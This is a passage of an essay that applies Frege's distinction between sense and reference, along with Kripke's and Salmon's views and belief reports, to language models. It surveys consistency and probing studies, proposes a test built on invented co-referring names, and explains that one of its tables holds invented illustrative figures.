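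A model would score best on the clustering measure if every mention of Orwell had exactly the same vector. But then the vectors would not distinguish "George Orwell" from "Eric Blair", and the model could not have a different sense for each name. For the names to differ in sense, their vectors would have to give access to the same information about the man after the model learned that they co-refer, while still recording which name the text used. Sakata and colleagues also doubt that perfect clusters are always desirable, but their reason is that some overlap may be useful. For example, overlap between painters and musicians may record that both are artists.

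### Multisense consistency in GPT-3.5

An earlier test took its inspiration from Frege directly. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 a question, had the model translate or paraphrase the question itself, and then asked it the new version. They reasoned that if the model produced both versions as equivalent, it should answer them in the same way. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer to question *i* and *r<sub>i</sub>*\* is the answer to its new version, the consistency over *n* questions is

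$$C(R, R^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i, r_i^*)$$

where *f* is 1 if the two answers count as the same and 0 if they do not. The answers need not be correct. If the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German, it is wrong but consistent.

GPT-3.5 sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so Ohmer and colleagues asked the English questions twice and used the result as a baseline.

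| Task | Same question twice | English paraphrase | German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic medalists in downhill skiing | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Years in which writers were born | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| Cities where companies have their headquarters | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0% | 56.3% | 51.2% |
| Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 96.8% | 85.2% | 88.8% |

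The model answered 117 questions about downhill skiing twice. Its two answers matched on 104 of them when the wording stayed the same, but on only 72 when the second version was a paraphrase. For example, it correctly named Brigitte Oertli as a medalist in 1988 but answered the paraphrase with Karin Dedler.

The failures on these tasks are evidence that the answers depended on wording, but not that they depended on sense. Ohmer and colleagues call their use of Frege's term "sense" "loose", because different expressions can have the same sense. The paraphrase about skiing replaced "Who won the ... medal" with "Please provide the name of the athlete who won the ... medal". This changes the force from a question to a request but leaves the content almost the same. The names of the writers and companies did not change at all.

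In the task about whether one sentence follows from another, though, the model's paraphrase changed the question. The original instruction was to judge whether a premise "entails" a hypothesis, and the paraphrase used "supports" instead. Dark clouds support the claim that it will rain but do not entail it. Consistency was 64.0% when Ohmer and colleagues paraphrased only the instruction, and 86.7% when they paraphrased only the sentences to be judged. Some of the inconsistent answers may have been reasonable responses to a different question.

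The scoring also counted two names for the same thing as different answers, as with "Dublin" and "Dublino" or "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov". The examples Ohmer and colleagues list also include many real disagreements, so these scoring errors don't explain the overall result.

GPT-3.5 was more consistent when its first answer was correct. Ohmer and colleagues point out that a model can learn the right answer separately in two languages but is less likely to learn the same mistake twice, so agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that both versions draw on the same information. They add that the test mainly provides negative evidence, since even a perfectly consistent model could have mastered each form separately.

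### Later tests across languages

Newer models have the same problem, at least across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tests four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers drew ten answers to each question at each of two levels of randomness, translated the answers into English, and compared how often each answer occurred in each language. Comparing single answers could mistake chance variation for a difference between languages, since a model may waver between the same two dates in the same way in every language. Even with this method, the researchers found the models' factual answers "systematically unstable" across languages.

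Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether such failures come from not matching names across languages. They asked 12 open models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages and had them translate the names in each fact. When a model could not translate either name in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. But matching names was not enough to ensure correct answers, since the largest Gemma model matched at least one name in more than 99% of cases and was right in both languages in only 64%.

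Liu and colleagues then added the English name in brackets after the name in the original language. A Japanese question about France, for example, contained both the Japanese name and "France". This comes close to telling the model that the two names refer to the same thing. For OLMo 13B, a model trained mostly on English, they looked at the facts it got right in at least one of two languages. The share it got right in both rose from 39% to 55%.

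Liu and colleagues also tried *replacing* the original name with the English one, without telling the model that the two names refer to the same thing, and the share rose to 52%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the model a string it handles well, rather than from telling it that the names refer to the same thing.

### Dependence on form and dependence on sense

An answer depends on form if it changes when the wording changes but the sense does not. It depends on sense if it changes because the sense changes, while the referent stays the same. We can't separate the two just by replacing "David Guetta" with "Jack Back", because this changes the form along with whatever sense the names have. There are at least three explanations for a changed answer that do not require a difference in sense:

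- **Chance.** The model might have given a different answer to the same question. GPT-3.5 did so on 13 of the 117 skiing questions.
- **Surface form.** The tokens of one name may lead to the right answer less reliably. "Jack" and "Back" are common English words that mostly occur in texts about other things.
- **Missing knowledge.** Nothing in the model may connect the two names, so that it cannot use what it has learned about Guetta to answer a question about Jack Back.

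Missing knowledge is the hardest of these to separate from sense, because Frege's own examples involve it. The reader with the Eton list understands both names but does not know that Blair is Orwell. If a model has barely encountered the name "Jack Back", its wrong answer is more like one from someone who has never learned the word "cordate". Even if the model has information under both names, it might keep two separate records and merge them when it learns that both names refer to the same person. A difference in sense should leave some trace after the merge.

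### A test with three conditions

To separate these explanations, we could give a model two short documents about invented people, so that it cannot already know who is who. One says that C. J. Wynn wrote the novel *Eleven Herons*. The other says that Ruth Penhale, the only lawyer in the town of Alder, keeps bees. Wynn and Penhale are the same woman, but neither document says so. The model can answer each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The test compares three kinds of change:

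1. **Spelling variants.** "Did C. J. Wynn write *Eleven Herons*?" becomes "Did C J Wynn write *Eleven Herons*?" Misspellings would be less suitable because they could be someone else's name, although *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the public figures intended.
2. **Synonyms or translations.** "Does the only lawyer in Alder keep bees?" becomes "Does the only attorney in Alder keep bees?" In a translated question, the names should stay as they are, because someone can doubt that a name and its translation stand for the same thing, as Kripke's Pierre does with "Londres" and "London".
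3. **Co-referring names whose identity can be doubted.** "Did C. J. Wynn write *Eleven Herons*?" becomes "Did Ruth Penhale write *Eleven Herons*?"

Before telling the model that the two names refer to the same person, we would also check that it understands both names by asking whether Ruth Penhale keeps bees. If it cannot answer, its other answers about her are weak evidence.

We would then add the sentence "Ruth Penhale publishes her novels under the name C. J. Wynn" and ask all the questions again. The right answer about Penhale and the novel would then change from "can't tell" to "yes". In a control version, the added sentence would say that Penhale's *neighbor* publishes under that name. A model that still answered "yes" would only be reacting to the two names appearing together.

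Each pair of questions should appear both in separate conversations and in a single one. In separate conversations, the model cannot copy its earlier answer. A single conversation is closer to Evans's version of Frege's test, because both sentences are in the model's context at once. Answering "yes" for Wynn and "can't tell" for Penhale is coherent only until the model learns that the two names refer to the same thing.

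For scoring, we could adapt a measure from *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which considers only claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates how many it also judges correctly in another language. This avoids rewarding a model for being wrong twice. Here we would take the questions that the model answers correctly in the first wording and calculate how often its answer changes in the second:

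$$D = P(\text{different answer in the second wording} \mid \text{right answer in the first})$$

A change is not always a mistake, since it is the right response to the two names before the model learns the identity.

### What different results would mean

The figures in this table are invented. They show what *D* would be in separate conversations if one explanation accounted for nearly all the changes.

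| Invented figures | Chance | Surface form | Missing knowledge only | Difference in sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question twice | 66% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Spelling variants | 67% | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Synonyms or translations | 66% | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Two names, before the model learns the identity | 67% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Two names, after it learns the identity | 66% | 78% | 6% | 5% |
| Two names, after it learns the identity: would this be news? | 50% | 85% | 7% | 90% |

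A model that picked one of the three answers at random would change its answer two-thirds of the time, however we changed the wording. The row for two names before the model learns that they name the same thing is the closest to RedirectQA, but it barely helps us choose among the other explanations, because they all predict that the model will often change its answer.

Synonyms are more informative. A model that mainly matches strings will have trouble with "attorney" when the document says "lawyer", although nobody who understands both words could reasonably doubt the answer. The figure for two names minus the figure for synonyms is 12 points in the surface-form column, 90 in the column for a difference in sense, and 88 in the column for missing knowledge. Because the last two are so close, this comparison cannot separate missing knowledge from sense.

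Telling the model that both names refer to the same person doesn't show which explanation is right either, at least for questions about Penhale herself. On both explanations, the model should now answer that Penhale wrote the novel. But its answers to some other question might still differ depending on which name is used, just as another instrument can distinguish the names in Poernomo's theory.

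The last row uses such a question: would someone who has read only the document about C. J. Wynn learn anything new from the sentence "Ruth Penhale wrote *Eleven Herons*"? This reader would, but would learn nothing from "C. J. Wynn wrote *Eleven Herons*". A model that had merely merged two records would treat the sentences alike, while one that kept track of how each name presents the woman would answer "yes" for the Penhale sentence and "no" for the Wynn sentence. Questions about whether this reader "believes that Ruth Penhale..." or "believes that C. J. Wynn..." would use the same contrast.

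A model that only matches strings would also give different answers here, because the name "Ruth Penhale" does not appear in the document about Wynn. We would need to ask the same kind of question about the lawyer and the attorney. Someone who has read that the only lawyer in Alder keeps bees learns nothing from hearing that the only attorney in Alder does. If the model answers that the second statement would be news, its answers about Wynn and Penhale probably come from matching strings.

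Results from a single conversation need more caution, because the model may just repeat its earlier answers. That alone could lower the figure for synonyms in the surface-form column from 80% to 15% (again invented). But if a model has learned that Wynn and Penhale are the same person and, with both answers in its context, still answers "yes" for Wynn and "can't tell" for Penhale, no difference in sense can make that combination rational.

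The pattern in the last column would show that a model's answers vary where a rational person's attitudes could vary, which is what Frege's test requires of a sense. A philosopher who thinks names have no sense could accept this result and explain it by the different ways a reader can take the same proposition. The test also uses names introduced in a prompt, and the model may handle names from its training data differently. Developers could check this by adding the two documents to a model's training data and asking the same questions without including either document in the prompt.

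## Belief reports, where one name cannot replace another

Lois Lane admires Superman and takes little notice of her colleague Clark Kent. She does not know that they are the same man. If we treat the comics as true, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" seems true and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" seems false. The two sentences differ only in the name, and both names refer to the same man.

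This makes belief reports useful for studying language models. When a model gave a different occupation for David Guetta under another name, it made a mistake, because the facts about him do not depend on which name is used. But if a model is asked what Lois Lane believes about Superman and then about Clark Kent, giving the same answer both times is probably a mistake.

### Why the swap seems to fail

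In most sentences, we can swap names that refer to the same thing. Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. If we apply the same rule to "Superman is Clark Kent" and "Lois believes that Superman can fly", we get "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out that Lois's ignorance of who Clark Kent is explains only why *she* would not draw the conclusion. Her ignorance does not explain how a rule of logic could lead us from two truths to a falsehood, since the rule does not mention what Lois knows. The rule would even let us conclude that she realizes Superman is Clark Kent, because she surely realizes that Superman is Superman.

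In some sentences, one name cannot replace another for simpler reasons. "'Istanbul' has eight letters" is about the name, not the city. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", another name for the same painter, because "so" then refers to a different name. Replacing a description can also make a sentence about what could have happened false. The number of planets is eight, but replacing "the number of planets" with "eight" in "the number of planets could have been nine" makes that true sentence false.

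Logicians can handle the planets example by allowing swaps only between names, which pick out the same thing in every possible situation. This doesn't help with Lois, because "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are both names. Even synonyms can cause trouble. Someone might suspect that many people doubt that everyone believes all lawyers are *attorneys*, without suspecting the same about the belief that all lawyers are *lawyers*. A test that uses synonyms as a control should therefore ask plain questions about the lawyer, not questions about what people believe other people believe.

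### Two readings of a belief report

The Clark Kent sentence can also be read as true, because Lois has seen him fly and so believes that he can. On this reading, which philosophers call *de re*, the speaker chooses the name, and Lois need not accept that it applies to him. On the more usual *de dicto* reading, the words after "believes that" have to match how Lois thinks of him.

The difference is clearer with a description. Suppose someone says, "Lois believes the extraterrestrial who works at the *Daily Planet* likes her." Lois thinks none of her colleagues is an extraterrestrial, so the report is false *de dicto*. But Clark is an extraterrestrial who works there, and she believes Clark likes her, so the report is true *de re*.

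A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly may therefore have ignored the difference between the names or answered the *de re* question. A good test would use a less ambiguous question, such as whether Lois would agree that Clark Kent can fly.

### Frege's answer

On Frege's theory, a name after "believes that" refers to its usual sense, and the whole clause refers to the thought it usually expresses. Since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, they refer to different things in this position, and the rule for swapping names with the same referent does not apply. Frege can therefore keep his principle that the referent of a whole expression depends only on the referents of its parts.

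The theory has a cost. In "Lois believes that Superman can fly, and he can", the word "he" seems to take its referent from "Superman". If "Superman" refers to a sense there, the sentence claims that a sense can fly. Nested reports are awkward too. In "Jimmy believes that Lois believes that Superman can fly", the name seems to need a further sense that presents its usual sense, and it is hard to say what that would be. (Philosophers who think that names have no sense can avoid these problems by denying that the two reports about Lois really differ in truth value.)

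### Strong transparency

On Frege's theory, the same word stands for different things in different contexts. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what a system can learn about languages where this never happens. They were responding to another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system has to learn what computer programs do only from their code. Programmers often write tests asserting that two expressions have the same value, which could give the system some indirect evidence about meaning.

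Let *m(e)* be the meaning of an expression *e* on its own, and let *m(e | l, r)* be its meaning when the text *l* comes before it and the text *r* comes after it. A language is strongly transparent if

$$m(e \mid l, r) = m(e)$$

for every expression *e* and every context in which *e* is valid. In a language of simple sums, "2 + 6" has the value 8 wherever it occurs. Python is not strongly transparent, because "x" can stand for 2 in one part of a program and 5 in another.

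Merrill and colleagues supposed that a learner could make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A simple procedure is then enough for a strongly transparent language. Given "2 + 2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and stores that string's position. It stores the same number for "4" and a different one for "5". It can then tell whether any two expressions are equivalent by comparing their numbers, without further queries.

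Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of Python-based languages for which no finite number of questions is enough. They make no strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

The procedure for transparent languages does not record sense. It stores the same number for "7" and "4 + 3", although Frege thought that replacing one with the other could change the thought a sentence expresses. A learner could therefore fully meet this standard of understanding while tracking only referents.

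### The proof about opaque contexts

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* that a compositional language with opaque contexts cannot be strongly transparent. They call the context formed by *l* and *r* opaque if some expressions *e<sub>1</sub>* and *e<sub>2</sub>* satisfy *m(e<sub>1</sub>) = m(e<sub>2</sub>)* but *m(l e<sub>1</sub> r) ≠ m(l e<sub>2</sub> r)*. For example, *l* could be "Lois Lane believes", *r* "is a hero", and the two expressions "Superman" and "Clark Kent".

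A language is compositional, in their sense, if some function *f* gives the meaning of a whole from the meanings that its parts have in that position. Suppose that a compositional language has an opaque context and is also strongly transparent. Then, with *λ* for the absence of any text,

$$\begin{aligned} m(l\,e_1\,r) &= f\big(m(l \mid \lambda, e_1 r),\; m(e_1 \mid l, r),\; m(r \mid l e_1, \lambda)\big) \\ &= f\big(m(l),\; m(e_1),\; m(r)\big) \\ &= f\big(m(l),\; m(e_2),\; m(r)\big) \\ &= f\big(m(l \mid \lambda, e_2 r),\; m(e_2 \mid l, r),\; m(r \mid l e_2, \lambda)\big) \\ &= m(l\,e_2\,r) \end{aligned}$$

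The first and last steps use compositionality. The second and fourth use strong transparency, which lets us ignore the surrounding text. The third holds because the two expressions have the same meaning on their own. The result contradicts the assumption that the context is opaque, so the language cannot be strongly transparent.

The proof shows that *some* part of the sentence changes its meaning with its surroundings, but that part need not be the name. Frege thought it was the name. In the sentence about Giorgione, however, both names refer to the painter as usual, and "so" changes its referent. Some philosophers think that belief reports contain a hidden element that works like "so". The theorem is compatible with both views, so it doesn't favor Frege's.

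### The experiment with an artificial language

Wu and colleagues then tested whether context-dependent meaning makes a language harder for a model to learn. They built a language of logical formulas from "T" (true), "F" (false), "and", "or" and "not", and trained a small model with GPT-2's architecture on pairs of formulas with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign. They then used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether two new formulas had the same truth value.

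They also made a version of the language that was not strongly transparent. In this version, "(not T)" changes the meaning of every "T" in the part of the formula joined to it. For example, "((not T) or (T or F))" is normally true because of its second "T". In the altered language, that "T" means "false", so the whole formula is false.

The probe was right 98.8% of the time for the transparent language and 79.9% for the altered one. With an untrained model it scored about 50%, which is chance. The gap was smaller when Wu and colleagues checked directly whether the model predicted the right truth value for a formula, with scores of 97.0% and 91.1%. On the same check, a model with RoBERTa's design, which learns by filling in missing words, fell from 95.4% on the transparent language to 50.4% on the altered one.

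The results for the transparent language depended on the training data. The probe performed at chance when the data included only pairs of the form "a = b", and it reached 98.8% only after the researchers added "b = a", "a = a" and "b = b" for every pair. Ordinary text contains nothing so regular, since people rarely write sentences like "Superman is Superman".

This experiment is good evidence that context-dependent meaning can make learning harder for small models. But the altered "T" is more like "x" in a computer program than like "Superman" after "believes". It changes from one truth value to another, and a model could track that change without any notion of how someone thinks of a thing.

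### The experiment with English

For English, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, the largest models in their families, and again trained a probe on the activations. The probe received two sentences that differed in one expression and classified them as equivalent or not. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not equivalent, because she might be Gagarin's neighbor and want him over for dinner without knowing that he has been to space.

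The researchers used only facts that the model could complete correctly, such as "The official language of Laos is Lao." A failure would therefore not simply mean that the model had never connected the two expressions.

The probe scored 100% for both models. But this proved very little, because a probe could get every answer right by checking for a verb such as "wants" or "hopes". To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added a second clause, so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb:

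| Original sentence | Expression replaced | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin. | "Lao" becomes "the official language of Laos" | yes |
| He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin. | "Yuri Gagarin" becomes "the first person in space" | no |

The verbs are now the same in both rows, so the probe has to use information about which verb governs the replaced expression. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. With GPT-2-XL, the probe called most pairs equivalent, so it correctly classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5% of the others.

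"Equivalent" is arguably a reasonable answer on the *de re* reading, since the neighbor does want to meet the man who was first in space. Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would often judge such pairs equivalent. But this ambiguity does not explain why the probe could not learn the intended labels, because it was trained on them. The result also covers only what a simple probe could find in one vector per sentence. When the researchers trained the models themselves on the task, accuracy stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples but came close to 100% with many more, though the models may have found another shortcut.

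### What the English test left out

Each pair in the English test consisted of a name and a description. "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" have different intensions, since someone else could have been first, so a model that distinguished expressions only by intension could in principle pass.

"Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same intension if Kripke is right about names, so the Superman case requires a finer distinction. Wu and colleagues avoided pairs of names because they are hard to collect and because the standard theory of intensions does not handle them well. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means they did not test the example they used to introduce the problem. They also never used the verb "believes" in the test sentences.

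GPT-2-XL and BERT-large are far weaker than current models, so their failure is weak evidence of what language models can do in 2026. A brief search of preprints from 2024 onward found no repeat of the substitution test on current models, though one may exist. Newer studies of belief address other questions.

### Beliefs that are false

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 models could report a belief the user had just stated. The prompts had the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", to which the answer is always yes. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when *p* was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 22.0%.

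In one example, a user said she believed that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis and asked whether she believed it. GPT-4o answered that this was impossible to determine. The models did better when the belief belonged to someone called James or Mary, averaging about 80.7% for false beliefs. They reached about 90% when the prompt added that another person did not believe the same thing.

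In Frege's terms, a model that answers "no" because *p* is false treats the words after "believe that" as referring to a truth value and not to a thought. (Training that rewards models for correcting false statements could produce the same behavior.)

All of these models are now old. Avoiding the error also requires much less than handling the Superman case, because a model only has to separate what someone believes from what is true, without distinguishing between two beliefs about the same man.

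### How models keep belief and reality apart

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han looked for this separation inside models. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup.

The researchers copied a small part of a model's activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed. If copying from a prompt about a red cup changes the answer from "blue" to "red", the copied part controls the color. They used open models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

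They found two mechanisms in the activations. One, which they call a value slot, holds the color. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real cup almost as well, so the value slot is not specific to beliefs. The other, which they call a router, is active at the end of the question and determines whether the model answers from Anna's belief or from reality.

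To test whether the router simply carried a color, Steele and colleagues copied the router from a prompt about a different object in a different color. In every test case the model switched between Anna's color and the object's real color, and it never gave the color from the other prompt. When they removed the router from OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

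The models could also work out beliefs that the text did not state. In one set of prompts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The 3-billion-parameter models they tested could not do this reliably.

This is much better evidence than a correct answer alone, because the researchers changed the activations and predicted the result. The prompts were simple, though. Because blue and red are different colors, a model can distinguish Anna's belief from reality by storing two referents, without representing two ways of thinking about one thing.

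One could test for that with C. J. Wynn and Ruth Penhale, the two names for one invented woman. Suppose Anna believes that C. J. Wynn is a genius and does not know that Wynn is Penhale. The model would have this information, and it would have to answer that Anna would agree that Wynn is a genius but not that Penhale is. Researchers could then look for a part of the activations that affects the model's answer about which name Anna would accept, but not its answer about whom her belief is about. Steele and colleagues did not run this test, and a value slot that recorded only the referent would not be enough to pass it.

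### Moore's paradox

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that the speaker, by asserting that it is raining, presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families. They asked whether it made sense for a character called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

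The models were not just reacting to familiar wording. Paraphrasing the sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them. But when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 without it. This is the right response, because someone who reads a sentence aloud does not present herself as believing it.

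Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations, and separately which situations could explain what she said. The answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. Most of the models answered that she would not say "*p*, but I don't believe that" in this situation, yet they also accepted the situation as an explanation of why she had said it.

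In their written reasoning, the models mostly recalled a rule about assertion or looked for another way to read the sentence. About 47% of the 1,741 reasoning texts mentioned Moore's paradox by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The mismatched answers are better evidence for this than the reasoning texts, which do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Recalling the rule also doesn't rule out understanding the paradox, since a philosophy student may do both.

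### Other people's senses and the model's own

A current model that passed every test about Lois Lane would be able to handle the difference between how she thinks of Superman and how she thinks of Clark Kent. But it would not follow that the model's own sentences about him have a sense. A reader of the comics knows that Superman is Clark Kent and can still say what Lois would deny. This requires the reader to represent Lois's two ways of thinking of him, but not to share her doubt.

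A model might get the answers right by storing the sentences that Lois would accept. The American philosopher W. V. Quine considered explaining belief in a similar way, as a relation between a person and a sentence. But a woman who speaks only Czech, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can believe that Superman can fly without accepting any English sentence. A model is doing more than storing sentences if it handles her belief as well as Lois's and also recognizes that someone who believes a lawyer is honest believes that an attorney is honest.

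Conversely, a model that hasn't yet learned that Wynn is Penhale might have good reasons to answer differently about the two names, and still be poor at questions about what Anna believes. Evidence about the model's own use of names has to come from its own answers about Wynn and Penhale. Similarly, evidence from Moore's paradox would have to come from the model's own assertions, but Zheng and colleagues asked only about Robin.

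Frege's theory connects belief reports with the senses of public sentences. If a model prints "Lois believes that Superman can fly" and the sentence is true, then on his theory "Superman" refers there to its usual sense, so the name must have a sense. But the same is true of a photocopy of the sentence, so this does not show that the model grasps that sense.

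## The view that names have no sense

Referentialists reject Frege's explanation of belief reports. They deny that names have senses and hold that a name contributes only its referent to the proposition a sentence expresses. On their view, "George Orwell wrote 1984" and "Eric Blair wrote 1984" express the same proposition, whether a biographer or a language model produces them. The view is also called Millianism, after John Stuart Mill, who thought that a name simply stands for its bearer.

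### Kripke's arguments against descriptive senses

Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, attacked the idea that the sense of a name is a description, such as "the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great" for "Aristotle". If the name meant that, Aristotle could not have existed without teaching Alexander, but he might never have become a teacher. John Searle proposed a cluster of descriptions instead, so that Aristotle only had to have some of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Kripke replied that Aristotle could have had a different career and done none of the things we remember him for. We are still talking about Aristotle when we describe that possibility.

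This shows that a description does not give the meaning of a name, but it could still fix what the name refers to. The astronomer Leverrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If he named it "Neptune" before anyone had seen it, the name referred to whichever planet caused the disturbances. Yet something could have knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, and then Neptune would not have caused them. Frege expected a sense both to give a name's meaning and to fix its reference. Kripke's argument does not refute Chalmers's epistemic intensions, because they concern how the actual world might turn out, not what could have happened instead.

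Martha could talk about Obama even though the only thing she had heard about him was false. The handout *Kripke against descriptivism* gives Kripke's best-known case of this kind. The only thing many people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man named Schmidt really did the work and Gödel took the credit. If that description determined the name's referent, these people would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel", but Kripke thought they clearly would not be.

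Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a challenge to this case by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt in the story. If they are right, the case is weaker than it looked. But Stanley describes the case as one of many empirical arguments Kripke gave, and the argument from vague descriptions does not depend on it.

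Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, used vague descriptions to challenge Frege's main reason for believing in senses. "Tully" is another name for Cicero. Someone who has heard both names may be able to describe each man only as "a famous Roman orator" and still sensibly wonder whether Cicero and Tully were one man or two. If the sense of a name is the description she associates with it, the two names have the same sense for her, so a difference in sense can't explain her doubt.

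A Fregean could add "the man called 'Tully'" to the description. Kripke had already objected that such a description cannot explain reference, because it amounts to saying that the name refers to whomever it refers to. His objection seems right, but the added description would still explain the doubt. Kripke's arguments also have little force against a Fregean like Evans, who did not think the senses of ordinary names were descriptions.

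### One proposition under several guises

Referentialists still have to explain how a rational person can accept the Orwell sentence and doubt the Blair sentence. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, does this by adding a third element to belief. A person believes a proposition under a guise, which is a way of taking the proposition and not part of it. Let *F(A, p, g)* mean that person *A* is familiar with proposition *p* by means of guise *g*, and let *BEL(A, p, g)* mean that *A* agrees to *p* when taking it in that way. Then

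$$\begin{aligned} A \text{ believes } p &\iff \exists g\,\big(F(A,p,g) \wedge BEL(A,p,g)\big) \\ A \text{ withholds belief from } p &\iff \exists g\,\big(F(A,p,g) \wedge \neg BEL(A,p,g)\big) \end{aligned}$$

The reader with the Eton list agrees to the proposition when she reads "George Orwell wrote 1984" but not when she reads "Eric Blair wrote 1984", so she believes it and withholds belief from it at the same time. She would not believe it at all only if she did not agree to it under any guise.

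A surprising consequence is that the report "She believes that Eric Blair wrote 1984" is true, although she would deny it herself. Salmon likewise accepts that Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is Superman. He gives three reasons why such reports seem false:

- We confuse believing a proposition with believing that a particular sentence is true.
- We see someone refuse to assent to a sentence and wrongly conclude that she does not believe what it says under any guise.
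- We often choose the words of a report to convey the believer's guise as well, and then mistake this extra information for part of what the report means.

Salmon compares the extra information to the suggestion in "Jane became pregnant and she got married" that the pregnancy came first. The sentence is true even if the wedding came first, but some speakers may think it false.

David Braun agrees with Salmon about which reports are true but not about why they seem false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that ordinary speakers are sophisticated enough to convey information about *how* someone believes something. He thinks that "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" suggest different things even on their own, and that this is enough to explain our judgments about the reports.

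Either way, referentialists have to say that most people are wrong about Lois. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, accepts this but thinks that a misleading suggestion is not enough to explain the error. "The Professor is sober this morning" suggests that he is often drunk, but if he were sober, nobody would deny the sentence because of that suggestion. People do deny that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. Explaining such a widespread mistake is the view's greatest difficulty.

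### Pierre in France and London

Kripke argued that the same trouble arises without swapping names, although the swap seems to cause it in the case of Lois.

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbors, without using a dictionary or a translator. He calls the city "London" and says "London is not pretty". He does not realize that this is the city he heard about in France, and he still assents to the French sentence.

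Kripke needs two principles, which people ordinarily use without stating them:

- **Disquotation:** if a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, she believes what it says. (The sentence must contain no ambiguous words or words like "I" and "you".)
- **Translation:** if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translation expresses a truth in the other.

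The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre assents to "London is not pretty".
4. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre now seems to have contradictory beliefs, but he could not notice this by logic alone, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Suppose he had instead said in French that if New York is pretty, London is too. Together with the belief he expresses in English, that London is not pretty, this would seem to imply that New York is not pretty. But Pierre would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion while thinking that the two names might refer to different cities.

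According to a stronger form of disquotation, a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence *if and only if* she believes what it expresses. Pierre is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But by step 2, he does. The stronger form therefore makes our description of Pierre contradictory, not just his beliefs.

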